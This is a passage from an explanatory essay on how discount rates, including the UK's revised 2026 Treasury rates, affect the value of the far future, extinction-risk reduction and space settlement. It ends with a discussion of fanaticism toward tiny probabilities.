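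The review recommends keeping δ at 0.5%, partly because that is the median in both the 2018 survey and the new one. The two results are not fully independent, since Freeman and Groom worked on both surveys and one respondent in 2026 defended 0.5% because it was the median in 2018. Such surveys can show which rates specialists find reasonable, but a median could still reflect a compromise between people who think δ should be zero and people who think it should be much higher. Freeman and Groom describe 0.5% as a judgement and accept that reasonable people will disagree, especially about effects on distant generations.

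That disagreement is a reason to use a lower rate for the far future. Suppose someone thinks δ is equally likely to be 0 or 1%, and averages the weights that the two rates give to each date. After a century, the average weight is 0.68, the same as under a constant rate of 0.38%. After 1,000 years it is 0.5, the same as under a constant rate of 0.07%, because by then nearly all the weight comes from the chance that δ is zero. Freeman and Groom describe a related result by the economist Antony Millner. If planners accept that they might later change their minds about ethics, and zero is the lowest rate they consider possible, they will agree on a δ that approaches zero in the long run, even if they start from very different views.

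## Do government discount rates apply to the far future?

Pure time preference made up only half a percentage point of the 3.5% discount rate the UK government used until October 2026. Two points came from the expectation that people will get richer, and the last point was an allowance for risk. Governments apply such rates to consumption, the goods and services people use, measured in money. An extra pound for someone in the future can therefore count for very little even if that person's welfare counts in full.

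### The Ramsey rule

Economists combine the first two parts in the Ramsey rule, which grew out of Ramsey's work on saving:

$$r = \delta + \mu g$$

Here *r* is the yearly discount rate for consumption, δ is pure time preference, and *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person. The symbol μ, written as η in the saving formula above, is how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer.

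The usual assumption is that an extra pound adds $c^{-\mu}$ units of welfare for someone whose consumption is *c*. If μ is 1.25 and consumption doubles, an extra pound adds only 42% as much welfare as before. If consumption grows at a steady rate *g*, it is $e^{gt}$ times as high after *t* years, so an extra pound then adds $e^{-\mu gt}$ times as much welfare as it does today. Multiplying this by the weight on later welfare, $e^{-\delta t}$, gives the weight on a later pound:

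$$e^{-\delta t} \times e^{-\mu g t} = e^{-(\delta + \mu g)t}$$

The weight on a pound therefore falls at a rate of δ + μ*g*.

Suppose consumption per person grew by 30% a year. With μ at 1.25, the growth term would be 37.5%. After ten years, people would be nearly 14 times as rich, and an extra pound would add only about 4% as much welfare as it does now. But if δ were zero, sparing one of them a year of pain would matter as much as sparing someone a year of pain today.

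UK officials already recognise this difference when they assess health projects. The February 2026 version of HM Treasury's *Discounting* sets a rate of 1.5% for effects on health and life. It leaves out the growth term because an extra year of life adds no less welfare when incomes rise. Under that guidance, a benefit 60 years away has a weight of 44% if it is a health benefit and 15% if it is an ordinary one. Freeman and Groom recommend converting health into money and using the standard rate instead. If officials also let the money value of health rise by 2% a year, as in current practice, the increase largely cancels the growth term, and the result is nearly the same as using the lower health rate.

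The growth term also depends on consumption per person rather than the number of people. If the population grew a billionfold and consumption per person stayed at today's level, *g* would be zero.

The growth term also can't keep shrinking the value of an extra pound for a million years. In the solar future, each person uses about seven times as much power as the average person today. If consumption rose in the same proportion, an extra pound would add about a tenth as much to a person's welfare as it does now, whether that person lived 5,000 or 500,000 years from now. (Consumption could grow faster than energy use, but probably not for ever.) If future people were poorer than we are, the growth term would be negative and an extra pound would be worth more to them than to us.

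### The UK's new rate

The old UK rate used a δ of 0.5%, a μ of 1, growth of 2% and a risk allowance of 1%:

$$0.5\% + 1 \times 2\% + 1\% = 3.5\%$$

In their review, published on 30 June 2026, Freeman and Groom keep δ at 0.5% but raise μ to 1.25 and lower growth to 1.5%, which is closer to official forecasts and the record of the last 50 years. They also subtract 0.5% for the chance of rare economic disasters. A safe pound is especially valuable to people who turn out to be much poorer than expected, and even a small chance of that raises its average value. The result is:

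$$0.5\% + 1.25 \times 1.5\% - 0.5\% = 1.875\%$$

Freeman and Groom warn against taking this figure too literally, because the formula simplifies a great deal and its inputs are hard to estimate. They compare it with government bond yields, their survey and other countries' guidance, and settle on 2% for a risk-free benefit.

They then add 1% for risk, as the old rate did, but for a different reason. They explain that the old allowance combined existential risk, individual deaths and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified amounts. They add their 1% because most public projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is doing well and people need them least. A new railway, for example, carries more passengers in a boom. Estimates of the right adjustment range from about 0.5%, using a model of social welfare, to 1.9%, using financial markets.

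Some projects do the opposite and help most when things go badly. Freeman and Groom call these social insurance projects and suggest a risk adjustment of −0.5%, which gives a starting rate of 1.5%. Suppose a pandemic programme lowers the chance of a £500 billion loss 75 years from now by one percentage point. The expected benefit is £5 billion, which is worth about £0.7 billion today at the standard rates and £2 billion at the social insurance rates.

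The review's rates fall over time:

| Years | Old rate | Review: standard | Review: social insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 | 3% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| After 125 | – | Explicit welfare analysis | Explicit welfare analysis |

Each rate applies only to the years in its own row. To value a pound in year 125, an official would discount it at 2.25% for 50 years, then at 2.5% for 45 years, and then at 3% for the first 30:

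$$\frac{1}{1.03^{30} \times 1.025^{45} \times 1.0225^{50}} \approx 0.045$$

The pound would therefore count for about 4.5 pence, compared with 2.7 pence under the old rates and 28 pence under the social insurance rates.

The government has adopted at least part of this. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reports that Chancellor John Healey confirmed the cut to 3% in the Budget. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, including a promise to review the rate every five years. HM Treasury updated *The Green Book* (2013), its main manual for judging public spending, on 28 October 2026 to reflect the new approach. The university's announcement doesn't specify whether ministers also accepted the lower rates after year 30 or explicit welfare analysis after year 125.

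### Why stop at 125 years?

A small error in a discount rate compounds over time. If the last rate in the schedule were 2% instead of 2.25%, a pound in year 125 would count for about 13% more. If officials kept using that last rate until year 1,000, a pound in that year would count for almost ten times as much at 2% as at 2.25%. Nobody can estimate a discount rate that precisely, so Freeman and Groom conclude that a fixed schedule is unsuitable for such long periods.

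Freeman and Groom recommend explicit welfare analysis for effects beyond year 125, projects that could transform the economy, and nuclear decommissioning. Officials would estimate how each option affects people's wellbeing instead of applying a preset discount rate to its costs and benefits.

The February guidance from HM Treasury told officials to repeat their calculations with a δ of zero for any project lasting more than 50 years. Freeman and Groom would drop this second calculation, which gives more weight to the far future, because they think a government should have a single best estimate of social value. Officials would instead show the undiscounted costs and benefits at each date, so that ministers could consider fairness between generations separately. Ministers would then have the relevant figures, but no guidance on how much weight to give someone living 1,000 years from now.

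For irreversible changes such as extinction, Freeman and Groom prefer real options methods, which place a value on keeping a choice open, for example by waiting, when a mistake could remove it permanently. They are discussing the environment, where extinction usually means the loss of a species, but the reasoning also applies to humanity.

### Why uncertain rates decline

The economist Martin Weitzman gave the best-known argument for declining rates in 1998. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, and whichever it is will stay the same for ever. It may seem natural to use the average, 4%. Weitzman instead averaged the weights that the two rates give to a later pound, as in the example of an uncertain δ above:

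| Years from now | £1 at 1% | £1 at 7% | Average | Equivalent single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.5p | 50.8p | 70.7p | 3.53% |
| 50 | 60.8p | 3.4p | 32.1p | 2.30% |
| 100 | 37.0p | 0.1p | 18.5p | 1.70% |
| 200 | 13.7p | 0.0001p | 6.8p | 1.35% |
| 1,000 | 0.005p | Almost 0 | 0.002p | 1.07% |

A constant 4% rate would make a pound in 200 years worth 0.04 pence today, about a 170th of the average in the table. The uncertainty here is mostly about economic growth, whereas the uncertainty about δ was ethical.

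The result depends on the uncertainty lasting. If the rate were drawn afresh every year, with an equal chance of 1% or 7%, high and low rates would mostly balance out, and the equivalent rate would stay at 3.9% for ever. Freeman and Groom looked for lasting differences in UK consumption data from 1830 to 2025. Ordinary ups and downs were too small and too short-lived to make the rate fall much. They found a substantial decline only when they allowed for the possibility of a long period of lower growth. With that possibility included, the rate falls by 0.75 percentage points over a century and hardly at all after that.

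Many people in their survey also expected growth to slow from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. With a μ of 1.25, that would lower the growth term by about 0.6 percentage points.

Averaging can also give the opposite result. If someone invests £1 at a return that is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, the average payout after 200 years is about £376,000, equivalent to a steady return of 6.6%. Over longer periods, the equivalent return rises towards 7%. The economist Christian Gollier pointed out this conflict in 2004, and in 2010 he and Weitzman argued that it can be resolved by accounting for how rich people will be in each case. A return of 7% for 200 years would normally come with enormous economic growth, so the large payout would go to people who were already rich and gained little from it. With that adjustment, both methods favour a rate that falls over time.

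Even a falling discount rate can reduce the present value of the far future to almost nothing if it never drops below 1%. The lowest rate that someone considers possible therefore affects that value far more than their average estimate of the rate does.

### US guidance

The United States went back to higher discount rates in 2025. In 2023 the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal regulations, had revised *Circular A-4*, its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, to use a rate of 2%, with lower rates for very distant effects. President Trump's Executive Order 14192 of January 2025 directed the office to revoke that revision and reinstate the 2003 version.

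Under the 2003 circular, agencies show their results at both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate approximates the rate at which people trade present consumption for future consumption, based on the return on long-term government debt. The 7% rate estimates the average pre-tax return on private investment. A dollar in 125 years is worth 2.5 cents today at 3% and 0.02 cents at 7%, so the choice of rate can decide whether a long-term project passes a cost-benefit test. For effects on later generations, agencies may add a calculation at a lower but positive rate.

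Unlike the UK review, the circular has no set date after which agencies should stop discounting.

### Small changes and whole futures

The Ramsey rule gives the value of a marginal change, such as one extra pound, which is small enough to leave the rest of the future the same. A flood barrier is marginal because people in 2100 will be about equally rich with or without it, but space settlement, extinction and a permanent jump in growth are not marginal.

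Multiplying the number of pounds by the value of a single pound misstates the value of a large change. Suppose μ is 1.25, and let one unit be the welfare that one person would get from an extra 1% of consumption. If a catastrophe destroys 1% of their consumption, they lose about 1 unit, as this method predicts. If it destroys 90%, the method predicts a loss of 90 units, but the true loss is about 311, because each pound matters more as the person gets poorer. The method overstates large gains, valuing a tenfold rise in consumption at 900 units when the true gain is about 175.

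A project can also change the discount rate. Suppose a new technology would raise growth from 1.5% to 3%. With a δ of 0.5%, the Ramsey rule gives a rate of 2.4% without the technology and 4.25% with it. A pound in 100 years is worth 9.6 pence at the first rate and 1.6 pence at the second. Neither rate is right for judging the technology, which would require estimating people's welfare in both futures and comparing the totals. Freeman and Groom give this as one reason why transformational projects need their own analysis. *Shaping the future under uncertainty*, from the IFoA, the UK's professional body for actuaries, raises the same doubt about using tools built for incremental decisions on projects meant to bring fundamental change.

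The rule is even less help with the question of whether a vast population should exist. It compares pounds that go to people at different dates, and it takes for granted that those people will be there. One way to see the gap is to write out a formula for welfare that fits a μ of 1.25:

$$u(c) = k - 4c^{-0.25}$$

Here *c* is a person's consumption as a multiple of today's average, and *k* is a constant. The value of an extra pound depends on how *u* changes with *c*, so *k* doesn't affect that value or the discount rate. But *k* determines whether a life is worth living. Someone with today's average consumption has a welfare of 1 if *k* is 5, and −1 if *k* is 3. On the total view, adding a trillion such people would be very good in the first case and very bad in the second. Two officials could therefore agree on the discount rate and still disagree about whether humanity should settle the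 galaxy.

### The case for using official rates anyway

The best argument for a market rate is that money has other uses. Suppose a project costs £1 million now and will give people £5 million in 100 years. If a safe investment earns 2% a year after inflation, the same £1 million would grow to £7.2 million. Someone who cares about future people as much as present people should reject the project and leave them the investment. This argument doesn't depend on a positive δ, and is a good reason not to fund weak projects just because they help later generations.

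Investing money for people in the far future helps them only if it reaches them. A government can't stop its successors from spending the fund, and if humanity dies out, nobody will be left to benefit. Market rates also cover a fairly short period. The bond yields that Freeman and Groom use are for maturities of up to 40 years and range from 1.7% to 2.2%. Nobody could earn such returns indefinitely, since £1 invested at 2% for 10,000 years would become about £10⁸⁶.

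A common official rate also makes spending decisions more consistent. If departments could set their own rates, one that wanted to build something with distant benefits could choose a low rate. Partly for this reason, Freeman and Groom recommend a single set of rates, varying only with timing and risk.

People who distrust philosophical arguments about δ may prefer market rates because they reflect real choices. Until 2003, as HM Treasury explains, the UK based its rate on what the money could have earned in the private sector. Choosing between market and welfare-based rates matters less now than it once did, since Freeman and Groom's welfare-based estimate of 1.875% is close to the current bond yield of just over 2%. They think people often exaggerate the difference between the two approaches.

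These are good reasons to use official rates for roads, hospitals and flood barriers, and even for deciding how much to spend this decade on preventing pandemics. These reasons all concern how to divide a budget among projects whose benefits people can express in money. We have to go back to adding up welfare to say what a million years of human life would be worth.

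## How much of a vast future is left after discounting?

If δ is 1% a year, a million years of steady welfare is worth no more than 100 undiscounted years of it. Welfare in year *t* has a weight of $e^{-\delta t}$, and the weights of all future years add up to 1/δ, which is 100 at a rate of 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%. Beyond a certain point, making a future longer adds almost nothing to its value, which depends instead on how soon the good part begins.

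### The Earth-bound and solar futures

Suppose the Earth-bound future, with 10 billion people at a time, starts now. The solar future, with 3.8 × 10²⁰, starts in year 1,000. Each lasts a million years, every life is equally good, and the total view is correct. The table gives the value of each in person-years (one year of one person's life), weighted by date:

| δ per year | Earth-bound, from now | Solar, from year 1,000 | Solar ÷ Earth-bound |
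|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10¹⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 38 billion |
| 0.1% | 10¹³ | 1.4 × 10²³ | 14 billion |
| 1% | 10¹² | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 million |
| 2% | 5 × 10¹¹ | 3.9 × 10¹³ | 78 |
| 3.5% | 2.9 × 10¹¹ | 6.8 million | 0.00002 |

At 3.5%, the whole million years of the solar future counts for as much as the first six hours of the Earth-bound one. The two are equally good when the delay exactly cancels the difference in population:

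$$3.8 \times 10^{10} \times e^{-1000\delta} = 1, \quad \text{so} \quad \delta = \frac{\ln(3.8 \times 10^{10})}{1000} \approx 2.4\%$$

The 2.4% threshold depends on when the solar future starts. If it started after 1,300 years, as the earlier estimate for 2% growth in energy use implies, the ranking would flip at 1.9%.

The solar future therefore ranks higher at the rates most experts recommend for δ. It ranks lower at 3.5%, but that was the UK's old rate for discounting money, and applying it to welfare would wrongly reverse the ranking.

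### Can expansion outrun discounting?

At a constant discount rate, even a very large population counts for little if it lives far enough in the future. At 1% a year, 10³⁰ lives about 6,900 years from now count for as much as one life today. Squaring the number of lives, to 10⁶⁰, only doubles that time to 13,800 years. At 0.1%, the time for 10³⁰ lives is 69,000 years.

A civilisation that spread through space would keep growing, though, and one might expect its growth to make up for the falling weights. If it expands in all directions at a constant speed, the volume it has settled grows with the cube of time. If value grows in the same way, the discounted total is proportional to:

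$$\int_0^\infty t^3 e^{-\delta t}\,dt = \frac{6}{\delta^4}$$

Without discounting, this total would grow without limit, but any positive δ makes it finite because the weights eventually fall faster than the volume rises. At δ = 0.1%, the settled volume grows eightfold between year 10,000 and year 20,000, but the weight on each life falls by a factor of 22,000.

At that rate, the weighted value per year peaks in year 3,000, half of the total arrives by about year 3,700, and 99% arrives by about year 10,000. Settlers travelling at a tenth of light speed would by then have gone 1,000 light years, about a hundredth of the width of the Milky Way. The rest of the galaxy and all the galaxies beyond it would add almost nothing.

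The fourth power makes the total extremely sensitive to δ. Lowering the rate from 0.1% to 0.01% multiplies the total by 10,000. At very low rates the formula overestimates the total, because the affectable universe has an edge and stars are far sparser outside the Milky Way.

These results depend on the weight falling towards zero. If it levelled off at a tenth instead, as in the partiality formula suggested earlier, the solar future would still be worth about 38 billion times as much as the Earth-bound one.

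### Is it better to be fast or safe?

Bostrom estimates that each second of delay in settling space means losing 10²⁹ potential lives, but concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, because a delay loses only a small part of the future while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. By Bostrom's reckoning, lowering existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

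Galaxies last for billions of years. If a steady future ends on a fixed date a billion years from now, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of it. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point gains about as much if survival is otherwise nearly certain. The delays that people could realistically cause or prevent last years or decades, so even a slight change in the chance of survival matters more than they do.

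In Ord's more general version, a short delay reduces the total value of the future by roughly the length of the delay multiplied by the difference between humanity's yearly value at the end of its history and its yearly value today. A longer history doesn't increase this loss unless humanity also ends at a higher yearly value, but it does increase the loss from an existential catastrophe.

Both calculations assume that the date of humanity's end is fixed, as it would be if we lasted until the stars burned out. If humanity instead ends soon after it invents some deadly technology, delaying all progress by a year also postpones the end by a year. People then get an extra year at today's level and lose nothing. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) concludes that whether faster progress is good depends heavily on which kind of ending humanity faces. With a positive δ, faster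 progress could still look good even if it brought the end forward, but only because we would be giving too little weight to the people who lost out.

Discounting changes Bostrom's exchange rate drastically. A delay of *D* years multiplies the value of everything after it by $e^{-\delta D}$. When survival is nearly certain, one percentage point of risk is worth the delay that shrinks the future by 1%:

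$$e^{-\delta D} = 0.99, \quad \text{so} \quad D \approx \frac{0.01}{\delta}$$

With a discount rate δ of 0.1% per year, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival justifies a delay of up to 10 years, compared with 10 million years without discounting. At 1%, it justifies only one year. A delay of 10 million years would be justified only if δ were no higher than about one part in a billion per year. The justified delay is a little longer when survival is less likely, because one percentage point is then a larger share of the total chance. If the chance of survival is 50%, the limit at 0.1% rises from 10 years to 20.

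Bostrom remarked that "some degree of time-discounting" would not change the conclusion that unused stars are an enormous loss. This is right for the solar future, where each second of delay still loses the equivalent of about 7 million lives today with δ at 1% and a start in year 1,000. But Bostrom's figure covers the whole Virgo Supercluster, which stretches some 55 million light years in every direction. After one million years, a δ of 0.1% reduces the weight on each life to about 10⁻⁴³⁴. The loss would still be enormous, but nearly all of it would come from the closest stars.

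The priority on safety also survives discounting, though in a weaker form. With a δ of 0.1%, a two-year delay that removes one percentage point of risk is still worthwhile, but a 50-year delay is not.

A person-affecting view changes the balance for another reason. Bostrom assumed that sudden extinction would cut an average of 40 years from each existing life, so reducing the risk by one percentage point adds about five months to each person's life expectancy. If nobody alive today will live to see space settlement, extinction is comparable to other great disasters, such as hunger or disease. But if new technology could extend their lives indefinitely, some could die of old age because it was delayed, and someone with this view would have to weigh getting the technology sooner against reducing the risk of extinction.

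### Extinction risk works like a discount rate

The weight on a future century also falls if humanity might not survive to see it. If the risk of extinction is constant, the chance of surviving to each later century shrinks by the same proportion, as an exponential discount factor does. An extinction risk of 20% per century has the same effect as a discount rate of 0.22% a year, and a risk of 39% per century has the same effect as a rate of 0.5% a year.

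The difference is that people can lower the hazard. Ord (2014), in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, set out a simple model in which doing so is very valuable, but not overwhelmingly so. The philosopher David Thorstad develops that model in *High risk, low reward*. As described earlier, every century has the same value, here *v*, and the same hazard *r*, so the expected value of the future is:

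$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

Now suppose someone removes all of this century's risk but leaves later risks alone. Every term loses one factor of (1 − *r*):

$$v + v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + \dots = \frac{v}{r}$$

The second sum exceeds the first by exactly *v*, so making this century perfectly safe adds one century's worth of value, whatever the hazard is. The expected future grows from four centuries to five at a hazard of 20%, and from 999 to 1,000 at 0.1%. The gain is the same because a higher hazard means more risk to remove but a proportionally shorter expected future for survivors.

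Smaller reductions gain proportionally less. Halving this century's risk is worth half as much as a century of life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. If a century contains 12.5 billion lives, removing a trillionth of this century's risk would save about a hundredth of a life in expectation. Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

A project that removes a fixed amount of extinction risk is worth less when the risk is higher. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth of a percentage point adds half a year to the expected future if the hazard is 20% per century, and 50 years if it is 0.2%. In this model, high estimates of extinction risk therefore undermine the claim that preventing extinction matters more than anything else, although people often cite them to support it.

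Even an action that reduced the risk in every future century might gain little. If the risk started at 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth would be worth only five-ninths of a century, while cutting it by nine-tenths would be worth 45 centuries.

The assumption that every century is equally valuable matters a great deal. The next table shows the gain from removing all of this century's risk if later centuries become more valuable, in units of the value of the present century:

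| How the value of a century grows | Hazard 20% | Hazard 2% | Hazard 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In proportion to time | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| With the square of time | 45 | 4,950 | 499,500 |
| With the cube of time | 605 | 735,050 | 750 million |

Growth with the cube of time would fit steady expansion through space. Thorstad doubts that such expansion will happen, because demographers expect the population to shrink and settlers would have to keep spreading in every direction for centuries. Expansion would also have to start soon, because at a hazard of 20% per century, humanity would have only an 11% chance of surviving the next ten centuries.

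### Will the risk fall?

The one-century result relies on the hazard staying constant. Carl Sagan and others have argued that humanity is instead passing through a time of perils, in which new technology makes extinction unusually likely, and that the risk will drop if we survive it. Suppose the hazard is *r* for the next *N* centuries and then falls for good. Removing this century's risk now gains:

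$$v\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + r(1-r)^{N-1}V_{\text{safe}}$$

The first part is never more than one century. The second multiplies the chance that humanity would have died out this century by the chance that it survives the remaining dangerous centuries, and by the value of the safe future after them. With *r* at 20%, the gain in centuries is:

| Length of dangerous period | Later hazard 1% | Later hazard 0.1% | Later hazard 0.01% |
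|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 16 | 160 | 1,600 |
| 10 centuries | 3.6 | 28 | 269 |
| 20 centuries | 1.3 | 3.9 | 30 |
| 50 centuries | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A gain of 1,600 centuries amounts to about 20 trillion lives with the Earth-bound population, and 38 billion times as many with the solar population. That gain requires the hazard to fall 2,000-fold within two centuries. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity is very unlikely to survive to the safe period, so making this century safer adds little to the expected number of lives then.

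Thorstad is unconvinced by the usual reasons for expecting such a fall. One is that humanity will become wiser, perhaps by uniting politically so that governments consider everyone a catastrophe would kill. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so unity would multiply the number of people their governments consider by at most 20. Even if the hazard fell in the same proportion, from 20% to 1%, the gain would be at most 16 centuries.

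The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a better argument. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his model, the hazard can rise at first, but this spending can then bring it down towards zero. Thorstad objects that the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas the risks that worry most pessimists, such as engineered diseases and hostile AI, come from technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. And the model assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, but each country has an incentive to leave the cost to others.

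Spreading into space would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 10,000 from natural risks and 1 in 6 from all risks together. A disease or a hostile AI system could also reach Mars. Settlements light years apart would be safer, but they would come too late to make the dangerous period short.

These objections show that nobody has established that the risk will fall, but it still could. A constant 20% hazard per century would leave humanity with about a 10⁻⁹⁶⁹ chance of lasting a million years, which is far more pessimistic than the evidence supports. *Homo sapiens* has already survived about 3,000 centuries, so the hazard must have been much lower than 20% for nearly all of that time. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's paper, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead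 as saying that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years.

The same critique points out that even a constant hazard might be very low. Nicholas Stern put the risk of extinction at 0.1% a year, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks is at least ten times too high. Humanity's expected lifespan would be 1,000 years at Stern's rate and 10,000 years at a tenth of it. Someone who finds these two rates equally credible should expect 5,500 years, the same as under a single rate of 0.018% a year, which is much closer to the lower rate than to Stern's.

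Uncertainty about the hazard makes the future more valuable, but it doesn't by itself change the result that removing this century's risk gains at most one century's worth of value. A commenter in *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* imagines a constant hazard that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100% per century. Our estimate of it would start at a half, then fall to a third after one century of survival, a quarter after two, and so on. The chance of lasting a million years would be about 1 in 10,000, rather than 10⁻⁹⁶⁹. But the gain is at most one century for every constant hazard, so it is also at most one century on average. A larger gain requires the hazard itself to fall, or later centuries to become more valuable.

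Even a modest chance that existential risk will fall makes safety worth much more than one century. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes this strong argument. Suppose there is a 1% probability that two dangerous centuries are followed by a hazard of 0.01% per century, and a 99% probability that the hazard stays at 20%. The expected gain from safety is then about 17 centuries. To keep that value close to one century, Thorstad would need the probability of a short, dangerous period to be well under one in a thousand, and his objections don't justify that much confidence.

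### Later events can cancel what we do

The effects of saving humanity could also end in other ways. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) compares spending $1 million on health programmes in poor countries, which would give people about 10,000 extra years of healthy life, with spending it on work to reduce the risk that humanity dies out within the next thousand years.

Tarsney assumes that if all of humanity spent a thousand years working on nothing but the second project, it would raise the chance of survival by only one percentage point. A million dollars pays for about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of that total, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

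After that thousand years, two kinds of event can cancel the benefit of the earlier rescue. A later catastrophe could kill everyone. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species could have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere and taken its place. If such events happen at a rate of *r* a year, the chance that the benefit remains after *t* years is $e^{-rt}$, so *r* acts as another discount rate.

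Tarsney considers a civilisation that stays on Earth with its present population and one that spreads at a tenth of light speed, with 300 million people around each star. The table shows how many times as valuable as the health programmes the survival project would be:

| Chance of a cancelling event each year | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity spreads through space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
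| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 47 million |

If humanity spreads, the survival project is the better choice when the yearly chance is below about 1 in 7,400, or roughly 1.3% per century. The gain rises steeply because it contains the same fourth power as the discounted total for expansion. If humanity stays on Earth, the yearly chance must be below 1 in 83 million. That seems very unlikely, given how many things could go wrong or evolve in that time.

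That second threshold depends heavily on Tarsney's deliberately low estimate of what the money can achieve. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and life on Earth became 100 times as valuable as it is now, one cancelling event about every 170 years would be rare enough.

Tarsney doesn't know the true value of *r* and thinks it could be anything from 1% a year to almost zero. Averaging over the possibilities favours the survival project. A one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity spreads and a one-in-a-thousand chance that *r* is then no more than one in a million are enough to make the project 47 times as valuable as the health programmes. That result comes almost entirely from a scenario with a probability of one in a million.

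Pure time preference would have a much larger effect here than most of Tarsney's uncertainties. Its rate, δ, adds to *r*, so with these inputs a δ above about 0.014% a year, less than a thirtieth of the UK's 0.5%, would favour the health programmes even if nothing could cancel the benefit of survival.

### Does fear of extinction make people impatient?

If extinction risk works like a discount rate, people who believe in the risk may care less about the future, including about preventing extinction. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models this effect. In each period, each person has a constant chance *m* of dying, regardless of age, and humanity has a constant chance *M* of going extinct. People in the model have no other reason to discount the future.

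A purely selfish person treats the risk of individual death, *m*, and the risk of extinction, *M*, alike, so each period's weight is (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*) times that of the period before. Someone who cares equally about their descendants can ignore *m* if the population is stable, because a new person replaces each one who dies. They still discount for extinction, which would kill their descendants too, so their discount factor is 1 − *M*.

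A selfish person who has a 1.25% yearly chance of death and puts extinction risk at 0.1% a year discounts future benefits at about 1.35% a year, while a person who cares about the whole family line discounts them at 0.1%. If both raise their estimate of extinction risk to 0.3%, their rates rise to about 1.55% and 0.3%, and each gives 18% less weight to a benefit 100 years away.

Growiec and Prettner also consider a "selfish gene" perspective, in which parents value their children's welfare less than their own because each child carries only about half of a parent's genes. People then discount somewhat for their own mortality even when the population is stable, but they still discount fully for extinction.

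From this they conclude that acknowledging a greater danger could weaken the incentive to prevent it, and that this helps explain why governments spend so little on the problem. The first half of the argument is sound for ordinary long-term investments such as a sea wall or a pension fund, which are worth less if there may be nobody left to use them.

The argument is much weaker for measures that reduce extinction risk. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception when people believe a measure will work, because those people would expect a safer future and discount it less. But people would rarely pay for a measure they didn't expect to work, so the exception covers most of the cases that matter. Their model also doesn't let people choose how much to spend on safety. In Ord's simple model, cutting this century's risk by a given proportion has the same benefit at every level of hazard, so greater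 danger doesn't weaken the incentive to do it. Greater danger does weaken the incentive if a measure instead cuts the risk by a fixed number of percentage points.

Growiec and Prettner offer no evidence that people who fear extinction become more impatient. They also note that governments currently act as if the risk were close to zero. If so, impatience caused by fear of extinction can't explain why governments have spent so little, though it could limit what they spend once they take the danger seriously.

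## How much should a tiny chance of a vast future count?

Tarsney's survival project beats the health programmes almost entirely because of a one-in-a-million scenario, and much smaller chances can dominate in the same way. Suppose a government can either save a billion lives for certain or take a one-in-10¹⁵ chance of creating 10³⁰ good lives. If every life counts equally, the expected value of the gamble is:

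$$10^{-15} \times 10^{30} = 10^{15} \text{ lives}$$

That is a million times the value of the certain billion, although the gamble has a 99.9999999999999% chance of achieving nothing. Even at odds of one in 10²⁰, the gamble would have the higher expected value. If the prize were 10⁴⁵ lives, Newberry's total for biological people across the affectable universe, any chance above one in 10³⁶ would give the gamble a higher expected value than the certain billion.

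Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines fanaticism as the view that, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, a gamble with that probability of winning is better than the benefit if its finite prize is large enough. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) gives a real-world example in which, on Bostrom's most conservative figures, cutting existential risk by one part in 10²⁴ would be better than saving 100,000 lives.

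### Fifty thousand good trades

It may seem easy to avoid fanaticism by refusing such gambles, but Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that refusing them also has a high price. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 0.1% chance of failing. Each later offer multiplies the years by ten and the chance of success by 0.999:

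| Trades accepted | Happy years if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 700 | 10⁷⁰⁰ | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent and multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. But someone who accepts them all gives up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

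Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have at least one of three unattractive properties:

- A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain benefit, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough finite one.
- A timid theory sometimes allows people to refuse any increase in a payoff, however large, to avoid a slight fall in its probability, however strictly we define "slight".
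- A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

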